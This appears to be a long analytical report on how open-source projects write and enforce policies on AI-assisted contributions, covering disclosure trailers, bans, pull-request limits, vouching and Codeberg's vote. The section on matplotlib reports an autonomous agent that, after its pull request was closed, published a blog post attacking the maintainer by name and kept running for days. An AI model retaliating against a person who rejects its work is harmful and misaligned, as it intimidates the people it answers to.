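Projects are much less tolerant of AI-written messages than of AI-written code. Of the 119 policies that cover messages, 78 forbid using AI to write them, while 42 of the 276 that cover code forbid AI-written code. So at least 36 projects ban AI-written messages without banning AI-written code. The developers of the database DuckDB, for instance, may hide any comment they believe a model wrote.

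Nelson (2026), who wrote the LLM policy for the repository that holds Rust's compiler and standard library, explains the reasons for it from a reviewer's side in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Nelson says contributors waste everyone's time when they answer reviewers with pasted model output, since a reviewer who wanted a model's opinion could have asked for it directly. Pasted answers also make reviewers wonder whether they are dealing with a person at all.

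Reviewers can test code no matter who wrote it, but they ask questions to find out what the author understands, and a generated answer doesn't show this. A ban on generated messages therefore protects the easiest check reviewers have on an author's understanding. The ban is hardest on people who need help with English, so some projects make exceptions for them. rust-analyzer's *AI Policy* lets contributors use AI to edit their English if the result still reflects their own ideas. For translation, it recommends that contributors write in their own language and add the AI translation in a marked quotation.

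### A full ban at Zig

Only 15 of the 281 policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Zig's *Code of Conduct*, one of the strictest, forbids generated code and prose, paraphrases of generated text, and the use of language models for editing, translation or finding bugs. Contributors may not share ideas from brainstorming with a chatbot, even in their own words, or talk about using one. People who don't write English may post in their native language and leave readers to translate.

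The ban is now much longer than the version Willison (2026) quoted on 30 April, which dealt with matters such as pull requests and comments. The rules on editing, brainstorming and bug-finding are newer.

Cro (2026), who works for the foundation that develops Zig, explains the project's AI ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*. He writes that it often takes a maintainer less effort to make a change than to help a stranger make it, so a first pull request usually takes more work than it saves. The project accepts this because some newcomers become trusted regulars. One contributor added support for setting a Windows program's icon, and another did a great deal of work on Zig's cryptography. Like poker players, maintainers bet on the person, and the first patch is only a small part of what they hope to gain.

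Some AI-assisted pull requests to Zig wouldn't compile, and some were 10,000-line changes from first-time contributors. Others looked fine and their authors denied using a model, but their mistake-filled answers to questions made it obvious that they had. Cro accepts that someone could use AI and still be a good contributor. But Zig already has more newcomers than it can mentor, so he thinks it's irrational to spend that time on people who are less likely to become good contributors.

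The argument is sound as long as there are enough newcomers who don't use AI. If Zig can mentor only a few dozen people and has hundreds to choose from, it loses almost nothing by excluding a riskier group. A small library with four outside pull requests a month doesn't have that choice. Zig may also have fewer newcomers who don't use AI to choose from, since Hora and colleagues cite estimates that about 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, were using coding agents in early 2026.

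A ban can also turn away competent work. Bun is an Anthropic-owned program for running JavaScript. Its developers keep their own copy of Zig and made it compile Bun four times faster, but they don't plan to offer the change to the Zig project because of its ban. According to Willison, a Zig core contributor has explained why the team wouldn't accept that patch even without the ban, so Zig may have lost less than the speed-up suggests.

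### A human in the loop

LLVM lets contributors use any tool if they review the output first. This rule is the best-known version of the most common approach. LLVM's maintainers wrote in LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* that they had always managed without a formal ban on nuisance contributions, but that AI brought more of them in 2025. The project council accepted the rule after finding broad support for it.

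LLVM bans agents that act in its repositories or forums without a person's approval, including tools that post automated reviews. Its council has approved one exception so far, a bot that maintains some of the project's build files. When a pull request seems to break the policy, maintainers post a standard reply asking the sender to justify its value. They can then label it "extractive", so that other reviewers know it may not be worth their time. If the sender doesn't improve the pull request, maintainers can ask moderators to lock the conversation. Because the sender can reply, a mistaken judgement does less harm than it would if maintainers closed the pull request immediately.

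LLVM and rust-analyzer both restrict AI use on some easy tasks. LLVM forbids using AI tools to fix a "good first issue". For easy issues that come with instructions, rust-analyzer lets contributors use AI to understand the code but requires them to write the fix themselves. Its maintainers write these instructions so that newcomers can learn, even though fixing the problem themselves would usually take less time.

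The rules for Rust's main repository are much stricter than rust-analyzer's, although both belong to the same project. Contributors may privately ask a model questions or have it review their work without telling anyone. Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, they may not use one to write documentation, error messages or comments. Code that a model created is acceptable only as an experiment, under five conditions:

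- A reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it.
- It is extremely unlikely to break Rust's safety guarantees. Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from this condition but strongly discouraged from using the exemption.
- It is at least as good as other code in the project.
- Its tests cover every unusual case that the author or reviewer can think of.
- The author and the reviewer both commit to understanding it fully.

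The Rust Project stops merging AI-created pull requests if they make up more than half of those merged over six weeks. The pause lasts until their share falls below half, and for at least ten days. The limit is meant to do more than keep out bad code, since the pull requests it counts have already passed review. The project also wants to keep AI from becoming a practical requirement for contributing, which would favour people who can pay for it, and to preserve its members' own understanding of the code.

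Nelson describes a project that makes decisions by consensus but has no consensus on AI. Its AI policy needed approval from about 30 people in five teams. The policy is long, with many exceptions, and "everyone kinda dislikes" it. Nelson still defends it because moderators had already been enforcing unwritten rules that newcomers couldn't know about.

### Projects that encourage AI

Twenty policies encourage AI in code, often under the same conditions as policies that only permit it. The developers of Vector, a tool for moving data between systems, use AI themselves and recommend it to others, but ask people to "keep conversations human". PyTorch's developers also encourage it, but warn that a poorly guided model can produce pull requests that look correct and have major flaws.

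A few projects are more permissive. Contributors to Gemini Voyager don't have to understand every line that an agent generates. The developers of Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, welcome "vibe-coded" pull requests, in which a model writes the code and the person mostly describes what they want. They ask contributors to include their prompts or a session log if they can. Some of their instructions are written directly to agents, such as to reply to review bots' comments.

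This can suit a project where software does the first review and mistakes are easy to reverse. It would suit a compiler much less, because one wrong change there can put errors into other people's programs. Some of these projects are also relaxed about disclosure. The developers of the database ClickHouse see AI as an ordinary tool, like a keyboard, and don't require anyone to mention it.

### Copyright, signatures and ethics

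Most of these rules stem from concerns about reviewers' workload and the training of newcomers, but some projects also have legal worries. Many require contributors to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Kernel developers do this by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who signs takes responsibility for reviewing the code and for its licence.

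Signing honestly is harder for generated code, because someone who prompted a model usually can't tell whether it has reproduced part of its training data almost word for word. LLVM makes contributors responsible for keeping copyrighted material out and points out that regenerating such material with AI doesn't remove the copyright, but this doesn't make copied code easier to find. A ban would reduce the risk further, though only among people who obey it. The developers of the game engine Godot take a middle course and treat changes of 15 lines or fewer as generally too trivial for copyright to matter.

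Ethical objections are harder to settle by improving the process. Many members of the Rust project believe AI harms society and the climate too much for any use to be acceptable, while many others find it valuable. DeVault (2026), in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, reproduces the conditions for commenting on the draft policy, which barred any mention of AI's long-term social or economic effects, its environmental impact, the copyright status of its output, or moral judgements about its users.

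Leaving those subjects out probably made agreement possible. The policy still accommodates people who object to AI, since nobody has to use it or review code it wrote. A ban based on ethics could also outlast one based on review effort, which would lose its purpose if models started producing code that is easy to review.

### Disclosure rules that conflict

About half of the policies require contributors to disclose AI use, but they differ on what to disclose and where. Hora and colleagues found 105 mentions of where to disclose, of which 68 named the pull request's description and 28 the commit message. The most common requirement was a description of how the contributor had used AI (56 of 122), followed by the agent's name (40). Only nine policies required the model's version.

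Kubernetes, which manages software running across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description. They may not list an AI tool as a co-author or use an "assisted-by" trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message. Cosgrove, in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy*, published these rules for the project's steering committee in April 2026.

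The committee has two reasons. Everyone who co-authors a change must have signed Kubernetes' contributor licence agreement, which an AI can't do. Trailers such as "assisted-by" don't raise that problem, but companies had already begun using them to advertise that Kubernetes endorses their product.

Brendan Burns of Microsoft objected that the project's licence check lets through Dependabot, a GitHub bot that updates software packages, and asked why GitHub's Copilot should be treated differently. Benjamin Elder, speaking for himself, presumed that Dependabot's updates were acceptable because they are mechanical and involve no creative work.

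The Linux kernel takes the opposite approach to Kubernetes and asks contributors to put an "Assisted-by" trailer in the commit message. Sources disagree about whether the trailer must name the model, because the rule changed. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), published in April, describes the original rule, which had contributors name the agent and the model's version. The trailer is now "Assisted-by: LLM", and contributors can also list specialised analysis tools. The copy of the document in the kernel's source code has the same wording.

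Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote the change. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's patch on 22 July with the explanation that model names gave software companies "free advertising" and reviewers little information. Corbet was nervous about applying it without a consensus. At least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers from patches before accepting them, so the old rule wasn't working as intended.

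Kernel developers also argued about whether to have a trailer at all. Jeff Layton's *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* proposed dropping it because many people didn't use it and nobody had a clear purpose for the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that he uses the information, because he reviews a patch differently if a model helped write it. Another developer saw no more reason to list a language model than a compiler or a search engine, and wanted only a patch that met the usual standard.

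Kroah-Hartman gives the best reason for disclosure, and the simplified trailer satisfies it. But the trailer doesn't show whether AI wrote the whole patch or only its tests, which may matter more to a reviewer than the model's name. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's message, showed that an agent can easily add such details, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

The table shows how the requirements clash. The entries for RustPython, Kafka and Requests come from Hora and colleagues.

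| Project | Where to disclose | What to disclose | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Pull request description | Use of AI tools | AI co-authors and "assisted-by" trailers |
| Linux kernel | Commit message | "LLM" and any specialised analysis tools | "Signed-off-by" lines from AI agents |
| RustPython (Python written in Rust) | Both | Tool, model version and extent of use | "Co-authored-by" trailers |
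| Apache Kafka (data streaming) | Commit message | Tool, in a "Co-authored-by" or similar trailer | |
| Requests (Python library for web requests) | | | AI co-author tags |

Someone who contributes to several of these projects can break a rule while trying to disclose their use of AI. Claude Code's default signature, for example, is acceptable in Kafka but not in Kubernetes, RustPython or Requests. Maintainers should therefore treat a misplaced commit trailer as a formatting mistake. Where the rules are unclear, a note in the pull request description is probably safest, since it is the most common requirement and contributors can edit it without rewriting their commits.

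Many policies also ask for disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "substantial", which leaves the threshold vague. The developers of Kornia, a computer vision library, ask contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". They accept that the boundary between the last two is fuzzy and don't penalise anyone for choosing the wrong one.

### How the policies change

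Most policies are very new. Hora and colleagues also searched the 10,000 most popular projects for files devoted entirely to AI policy and found 92, of which only eight dated from 2025. By the time of the study, maintainers had revised 51% of the files at least once, and the median length of the revised files had risen from 45 lines to 50.

Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files had messages that explained the change clearly. Of those 31, eight tightened quality controls, for instance by requiring proof that an AI-assisted change works. Seven concerned disclosure, five stressed human accountability and five made the policy easier to find. The others restricted AI use or extended the rules to new activities, such as AI-written reviews. At least one project, the network-management tool NetBox, loosened its rules by replacing its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding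 agents.

Most of the changes that maintainers explained add rules, but these are a small part of all changes, and maintainers may be more likely to explain adding a restriction than relaxing one.

### The agent that matplotlib turned away

Many projects that accept AI-assisted code still refuse work from autonomous agents, and one such refusal became widely known in February 2026. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. Volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh wrote in a post, preserved by Longterm Wiki, that it has about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February, an account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request. Willison (2026) describes it as a response to a "good first issue" about a possible small speed improvement.

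Shambaugh closed the pull request. The account's website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous agents, and the project had reserved the issue for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it from the pull request.

The agent later posted an apology acknowledging that it had "crossed a line". Its owner eventually came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to Shambaugh's account, also preserved by Longterm Wiki, the owner didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

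Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, cites this rule in reply to people who asked why he hadn't simply merged good code. He adds that he had spent more time finding, measuring and describing the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself, so that a beginner could learn from it. The team later decided that the gain varied too much between computers to be worthwhile, so it wouldn't have merged the change anyway.

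About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. One reader of his post argued that he could have avoided the affair by rejecting the code because of its performance rather than because an agent wrote it. Another replied that a person whose code fails can learn from an explanation, but the agent would not have.

### Should a rule judge the work or its author?

The first reader has a point about fairness, because the sender can dispute or act on a reason based on the code, and nobody has to prove who wrote it. Linus Torvalds has taken a similar position on Linux. *The Tag They Had to Invent*, by Cafe Bedouin, reports that he told kernel developers in July 2026 that Linux is not an anti-AI project and that AI is a tool that should be judged on its technical merit.

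But judging the code takes more work. Shambaugh closed the pull request after just looking at the agent's website, while the team needed further discussion to discover that the improvement was fragile. A project that promises to judge every submission on merit has to do that work for every agent that sends one.

For a "good first issue", who writes the code matters more than the code itself. The maintainers could have written the fix themselves with less effort, but they wanted a newcomer to learn the project by doing it. Even a perfect patch from an agent would have taken away that opportunity.

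When a bug is urgent, the project needs the patch, and whether a model wrote it should matter much less. LLVM gives the example of a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler change preserves a program's meaning. LLVM's maintainers treat such a proof as strong evidence that the change is correct, whoever or whatever produced it.

Even then, the author matters, because somebody has to answer reviewers' questions, certify the licence and, as Cro points out, help when a fault appears after the merge. These duties require an identifiable person who takes responsibility for the code, even if that person didn't type it. In the matplotlib case nobody took responsibility, because the agent's owner was unknown and no one would answer for the attack the agent had published. That was a better reason for the rejection than the use of AI.

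### Rules that nobody can fully enforce

A rule against AI use is hard to enforce because reviewers can't reliably recognise when someone has used AI. Cro replies that this objection misses the point of Zig's ban, which is to choose contributors worth investing in. Maintainers do find some hidden AI users by talking with them, because those people don't understand their code, but a rule requiring understanding would catch them too. Honest people who use AI with care obey the ban and stay away. The ban's advantage is simplicity, since nobody has to argue about how much AI is too much.

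The Rust Project acknowledges that it can't enforce many of its rules. It wants to remove "plausible deniability", so that people must either follow the policy or knowingly break it. The project has since updated its pull request form, which has one box for contributors who used a model to create the change and another for those who didn't. Its review guidance lets a reviewer who asks about AI use close the pull request if the author deletes the question without answering.

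The project tells reviewers to report their suspicions privately to moderators rather than investigate them. It does not accept writing style as evidence, because people who write English as a second language, neurodivergent people and those who explain at length are the most likely to be accused. Only lying about AI use carries a fixed penalty, a warning followed by a possible ban. This is fairer than the approach of Deno, another program for running JavaScript, whose developers promise not to penalise AI use but reject pull requests on "suspicion" that the author has hidden it.

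Rust's approach still depends on contributors telling the truth, and it gives them a reason to lie. A contributor who ticks the AI box must already have a willing reviewer and thorough tests, while one who lies joins the ordinary queue. The form should get disclosures from people who would otherwise have kept quiet out of habit or uncertainty, but it will do little to stop someone who sends fifty patches and doesn't expect to return. Few people who send slop currently disclose AI use, as the flagged pull requests showed.

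### The case for one rule whatever the tool

Projects could avoid much of this by applying the same rule to everyone. LLVM's "golden rule" is that every contribution must be worth the effort of reviewing it, and it doesn't mention AI. NetworkManager, which handles network connections on most Linux systems, has added an AI policy, most of which would also make sense for patches written without AI. According to the text reproduced in It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, authors must be able to explain their patches, build and test them before sending them, and answer reviewers themselves.

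A rule that contributors must understand and test their patches covers careless handwritten patches as well as generated ones. It also avoids the need to decide what counts as AI use. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a discussion of Rust's rules, one participant asked whether they forbid dictating code to software that uses a model to correct misheard words, which some disabled people may depend on, and also asked about autocompletion in code editors.

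However, a neutral rule would let an experienced developer with an agent take all the beginners' tasks in an afternoon, and it wouldn't give Kroah-Hartman the warning he wants before he reviews a patch. A patch's value is also no easier to measure than AI use. LLVM's maintainers admit that they can't weigh it objectively, and they leave the decision to whoever is doing the work.

The neutral rule is therefore the best starting point, with a few additions where AI changes what a project gets from a contribution. For example, a project can reserve teaching tasks for people who write their own code and require a named person behind every submission. A short disclosure in the pull request is worth asking for if reviewers will use it and contributors aren't penalized for being honest. A ban on all AI-assisted code is harder to justify as a way to save reviewers' time, except in a project like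 Zig that has more promising newcomers than it can teach.

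## What barriers have projects and platforms put up, and do they work?

Written rules depend on people reading and obeying them, so projects also put up barriers that affect people who do neither. The most common are closing suspect pull requests quickly and banning people who send them. Some projects limit how many pull requests one person can have open, and a few take code only from people they know. GitHub built several of these barriers into its site in 2026. Maintainers who use them report relief, but nobody seems to have published before-and-after figures on queues, merge rates or first-time contributors.

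### Ten countermeasures

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against slop in the 281 AI policies they read, and sorted them into ten types.

| Countermeasure | Instances | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48% | rqlite, a database, may close slop without comment |
| Ban or block the sender | 39 | 21% | Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, bans repeat senders |
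| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 14% | Bitcoin's main software accepts no pull requests that agents open |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 5% | mypy, a checker for Python code, closes newcomers' mostly generated work |
| Require approval first | 6 | 3% | Docusaurus, which builds documentation sites, wants an issue before any big change |
| Give agents instructions | 4 | 2% | llama.cpp, which runs language models, has a message telling agents to stop |
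| Label the pull request | 4 | 2% | Vitest, a testing tool, uses the label "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 2% | Kilo Code, a coding agent, allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 2% | PocketBase, a backend for small apps, takes them only from collaborators |
| Denounce the sender | 3 | 2% | Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list |

The count covers only measures that projects have announced, and it doesn't show how often maintainers use them. A maintainer can change a GitHub setting without writing anything down, so limits and closures to outsiders are probably more common than the three cases counted for each.

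A ban on autonomous agents works only if somebody notices that an account has no person behind it. In their guide, llama.cpp's maintainers tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. This takes the maintainers no further effort and may work on an agent whose owner meant no harm, but nothing forces the agent to comply. The maintainers of Requests don't need to know who is behind an account, because they ban accounts that behave like bots, "whether they belong to a human or not".

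Vitest's maintainers label pull requests that appear to have had no human involvement, and a labelled pull request closes after three days unless a real person responds. McGugan found that people who send slop never follow up on comments, so this should remove a lot of slop, while an honest sender can keep their pull request open with one reply. But an agent can also write a reply, and then a maintainer has to judge whether it came from a person.

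### Closing and banning

Closing pull requests quickly saves maintainers the most time per submission, and they already do it. Half of the rejected pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied were closed within about six and a half hours. The policies mostly warn people that this will happen, but some also give reasons that a sender can act on. Apache Flink's developers, who maintain a system for processing data streams, list long unreviewed prose, padded commit messages and tests that don't exercise the change. rqlite's rule covers anything that "appears to be" slop, which leaves a wrongly rejected contributor with nothing specific to correct.

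Bans probably affect the sender more than the queue. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent only one. Even if all the projects had shared their bans and banned each sender straight after their first flagged pull request, they would have stopped at most 712 (40%), because the rest were first offences. A banned sender can also open a new account, as curl found on HackerOne.

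Projects also differ in how quickly they ban people. Oxc's developers ban people who repeatedly send slop. The developers of OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, may ban someone over "low-effort or incorrect" submissions made with AI. Read strictly, that rule would allow a ban for one honest mistake.

### What GitHub changed in 2026

In February GitHub (2026) added a setting that turns pull requests off and another that limits them to collaborators. It has since added finer controls. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives the dates of several.

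| Date | What maintainers can do |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn off pull requests, or let only collaborators open them |
| 9 April | See each contributor's role in the list of pull requests before opening one |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues |
| 6 August | Set one pull request limit for all of an organisation's projects |
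| 28 October | Exempt people from the limit by account age or past merges |

Under the February settings, a project that turns pull requests off hides the whole tab, including existing pull requests. This suits a read-only copy of a project kept elsewhere. If the project instead lets only collaborators open pull requests, everyone can still read and comment on them.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes the June control, which lets a maintainer limit how many pull requests a person without write access (the right to change the code directly) can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait until one closes or merges before opening another. Pull requests opened by AI agents count towards the limit, but drafts (pull requests marked as unfinished) do not. Maintainers can exempt trusted people through a bypass list without giving them write access.

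The limit makes senders choose which patches to submit. Someone with fifty generated patches can send all of them to a project without a limit, since each has some small chance of success. With a limit of two, every weak patch takes a place that a better one could have used. This discourages bad submissions a little and doesn't affect a person who has only one patch to offer.

Projects set very different limits on how many pull requests a user can have open at once. The curl team allows two. The developers of GRASS, a program for analysing maps and geographic data, can pick any limit from 1 to 1,000. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) explains that he set theirs at 20 because he wanted to stop a single user from flooding the project, but not to get in the way of regular contributors. He left the bypass list empty so that the limit would still apply if someone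 hijacked a familiar account. A limit of 20 protects against a runaway agent but does little to reduce ordinary slop.

Closing pull requests quickly also weakens a limit on open ones, because each closure lets the sender open another. If maintainers close every bad pull request after six and a half hours, someone limited to three open at a time can still send about 11 a day. Leaving slop open would block the sender but clutter the queue. Limits therefore help most when each pull request takes days to review.

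Per-person limits on pull requests do little against many people sending one each. When 39 contributors sent Transformers nearly identical changes, even a limit of one would have let them all through. GitHub concedes that a limit within one project does nothing about someone who sends work to hundreds of projects at once. McGugan and Ruiz describe the worst senders this way. GitHub was still exploring controls across projects when it published the post.

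The October exemptions save maintainers from keeping the bypass list by hand. A project can lift the limit for people who have had a set number of pull requests merged there or whose accounts are old enough. Past merges in the same project are fairly good evidence that someone understands it, but account age is much weaker evidence. Almost any minimum age would have exempted the contributor who sent Neil the spelling corrections, but not a careful beginner with a new account.

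### Asking before writing code

Some projects ask contributors to discuss a change before submitting code. Docusaurus's maintainers require approval for significant changes because they were receiving obviously generated thousand-line pull requests for features nobody had requested. As at FastAPI, the contributor describes the idea in an issue, and a maintainer decides from a paragraph whether the work is worth doing.

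In February GitHub was considering a control that would require a linked issue before anyone could open a pull request. Two-thirds of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied already had such a link, so that rule alone would have blocked at most a third of them, and senders could have got round it by opening an issue first. Requiring a maintainer to approve the idea first is harder to evade, but somebody has to read the requests for approval.

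Models can write issues too, which is presumably why GitHub extended the collaborators-only setting to issues in June. Chiang worries more about this change than about the limits on code, because people who can't program mostly report problems through issues. If a project restricts both, a stranger has no obvious place to report a crash. PocketBase's maintainers are less strict. They disabled outside pull requests after what they call LLM spam, but people can still open an issue or discussion and link to a fixed copy of the code. A maintainer who likes the idea can fetch that code, and nobody has to review the other submissions.

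### Vouching and denouncing

Ghostty's developer, Mitchell Hashimoto, built Vouch, a tool that requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for people before they can take part. GitHub groups it with older trust systems, such as that of Advogato, an early website where free-software developers certified one another.

Vouching has an advantage over banning because a new account starts with no rights, so a banned sender gains nothing by opening one. But it burdens every newcomer, since a beginner has to get to know a maintainer before sending a first patch, much as contributors once had to on mailing lists. Someone who has a good fix for a bug they hit at work may not bother.

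Ghostty also keeps a list of people who send bad AI work. Under its policy, the project blocks all future contributions from them and invites other projects to use the list. Hora and colleagues call this "name and shame". With a shared list, an account that sends slop to a hundred projects could lose access to all of them after the first few complaints, which a limit in one project can't achieve.

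Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose ten projects each wrongly denounce 2% of the honest beginners who send them a patch. If the projects don't share a list, a beginner who contributes to all ten has a 2% chance of being blocked at any given project. If they do share one and the mistakes are independent, the beginner has an 18% chance of being blocked at all ten. In practice, many of the mistakes would probably affect the same people, such as those who write through a translation model. Fewer beginners would then be blocked, but those few would suffer most of the harm.

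The list also hurts honest people more than its intended targets. Someone who generates patches in bulk can drop a denounced account and start another, but a student who hoped to show employers an account under their real name can't easily do that. Public lists of offenders therefore need at least a reason and an expiry date for each entry, and somebody to hear appeals. Projects that copy a list should use it to decide whose work to check more carefully, and leave blocking to a maintainer who has seen the work.

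Only three of the 281 policies include public denouncement, so there is little experience of how often such lists are wrong. Informal accusations are already common, though. Codeberg, a nonprofit code host run by its members, reports that people who worked hard to analyse a problem are being falsely accused of using AI, while others instruct their models to hide the signs. False accusations and concealment both make a list based on suspicion less accurate.

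### tldraw closes to outsiders

In January 2026 Ruiz's team at the drawing tool tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders until GitHub offered better tools. People could still report bugs and discuss ideas. GitHub released the collaborators-only setting the following month.

Ruiz's argument goes beyond slop. If a model can write the code once somebody has understood the problem, he sees little reason to have a stranger write it. His own team knows the design and can prompt the model. Outsiders can still offer a clear account of what went wrong or what they need.

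Ruiz's argument is strong for a company with paid developers, like tldraw. A volunteer project may have nobody to run the model, and its maintainers may not use the part of the software that is broken. De Icaza finds that even a flawed patch shows him a real user's problem, though a good bug report could do that too. Ruiz's argument also leaves out that someone who only writes reports doesn't learn to maintain the code, so the project has to find its next maintainers some other way.

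### Codeberg's ban on AI-written projects

In July 2026, Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to change its terms of use. About half of the active members took part. According to OMG! Ubuntu (2026), the new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools.

Codeberg's ban is mainly about what it stores, and only partly about what maintainers have to review. Codeberg complains that some single-developer projects with virtually no users take up as much storage and computing as some of its largest communities. A type of drive it used to buy for €700 now costs €3,700. It also objects to AI companies' crawlers, which overload its servers, and to people generating single-use programs that nobody will maintain.

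One of its guidelines does concern review queues. Users who send AI-written contributions to projects that forbid them may no longer be welcome on the site. If moderators act on it, this guideline gives a project's AI policy more force than most have, because a project on GitHub can ban such a person only from its own space.

Codeberg does not plan mass deletions or automatic scans. It says projects with an active community or a significant history from before language models are unlikely to be affected, and small experiments will probably be tolerated. So two projects with equally AI-written code can be treated differently, depending on who uses them. A cap on storage and computing would limit the cost more directly, because nobody would have to decide who wrote the code. But it wouldn't reflect the members' view that free software should centre on human collaboration, which was also a reason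 for the vote.

In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026), who created the Python web framework Flask, accepts that Codeberg may run its site as it likes, but he wants a code host to be predictable and reasonably neutral about the software it holds. He thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a company. Codeberg's guidelines partly support his view, since they are informal and many developers can learn from them only that they will probably be left alone. Other hosts may still follow Codeberg. In August SourceHut (2026) decided to change its own terms on generative AI, after consulting its users.

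### ESLint stops paying contributors

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, began paying outsiders for useful contributions in 2022. The project first set aside $1,000 a month and later 10% of its income. It paid out $51,180, almost half of it in 2025. ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, announced on 13 November in *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) that the payments had ended, and said the growing expense was not the reason.

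The ESLint team decided in 2025 that AI-generated pull requests should not qualify for rewards. It was happy to receive them, but wanted to reward people for the time they spent learning how ESLint works. It asked contributors to disclose AI use, but only some did. The maintainers then tried to identify AI-generated work themselves, which became harder as models improved.

Other people, whom Zakas calls "AI monitors", started to do it for them. They commented on pull requests to insist that a model had written them, searched the monthly payment reports for suspects and sent him private warnings about particular accounts. He writes that this took the joy out of the scheme. By November AI-generated pull requests dominated the project, and the team was tired of investigating them.

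curl's bounty had attracted false reports, but many of the pull requests that ESLint refused to pay for may have been perfectly good. The trouble came from making payment depend on who wrote the code. ESLint could have avoided that by paying for any useful change, but it would then have been offering money for patches that take five minutes to generate, which is the incentive that filled curl's queue.

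Ending the payments will save the team investigative work, but it probably won't reduce the number of AI-generated pull requests much, because most first-time contributors had never heard of the pool. The project may later have fewer returning contributors and new team members, because the money brought people back for a second contribution and some of them eventually joined the team.

### Testimony and missing figures

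The evidence that limits work comes mostly from three maintainers whom GitHub quoted in June, when it introduced the limits. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents, said the feature had helped his team want to review pull requests again, and he expected it to help with the backlog. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said it lets the project keep outside contributions at a level it can handle. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw was glad not to have to rely only on his project's own anti-spam bots.

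These accounts are believable and come from people with large queues, but they are first impressions that GitHub selected to promote its own feature, and none measures what the limits changed. McQuaid's is the most informative because he describes a specific problem that the limit fits. Enthusiastic users had long sent Homebrew many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews, and AI made this worse.

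The monthly count of labelled slop, a rough measure, barely fell in June and July from its May peak, although GitHub introduced limits on 17 June. Few projects had probably turned the limits on by July, so the count is weak evidence of whether they work where maintainers use them. It does suggest that simply making the feature available had no large effect in its first six weeks.

Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether blocking people or refusing pull requests is sustainable, and they call for research on how such measures affect legitimate contributors. GitHub could do much of this research itself, since it knows which projects turned on each setting and when. It could compare those projects before and after the change with similar projects that left the setting off.

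Such a study would need to measure more than the length of the queue, which a limit shortens almost by definition because people keep their extra work as drafts or never send it. It would be more useful to know whether good pull requests get a first review sooner and whether first-time contributors still have their work merged. The merge rate can also mislead, because it will rise if a project stops taking work from strangers, whose patches were always less likely to succeed than those of regular contributors.

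### What newcomers lose

Even a barrier that makes no mistakes will deter some honest people from contributing. A project can weigh this loss against the time the barrier saves. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests from strangers in a year and spends 45 minutes on each, or 75 hours in total. If one of those strangers becomes a regular contributor who gives two hours a week for a year, the project gets back about 100 hours. If none does, and the maintainers could have written the few good patches themselves, refusing pull requests from strangers would have saved them time.

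The result depends on how often outside contributors stay, which most projects could work out from their own history. ESLint and Zig have both gained team members who began as outsiders. A small library that has gained none in ten years loses less by closing to outsiders. Faster review would also remove much of the case for closing, because at five minutes for each obvious rejection, most of the 75 hours disappear.

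A limit on open pull requests doesn't affect a newcomer with one careful patch. Prior approval requires them to write a paragraph and wait, and vouching requires an introduction. If the project closes to outsiders, they can't contribute code. Projects should therefore start by limiting open pull requests and quickly closing poor ones with an explanation, and move to vouching or closing to outsiders only if these measures fail. tldraw and PocketBase both called their closures temporary, but a temporary barrier can easily stay because the maintainers never see the contributors it turned away.

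### Malicious changes from trusted accounts

Chiang argues that barriers against strangers also do little to stop deliberate attacks, and that projects are treating a problem of volume as one of trust. In 2024 someone who had spent about two years as a helpful contributor to xz, a widely used compression tool, planted a backdoor in it. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. In both cases the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted.

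None of the barriers above would have stopped either attack. The xz attacker had a long record of accepted work, so GitHub's October exemptions would have lifted any limit, and a maintainer would have vouched for the attacker. Someone who steals an account also gets its owner's reputation. Chiang says most projects justify their barriers as protecting maintainers' time, which is fair, but he worries that people will also rely on them for security.

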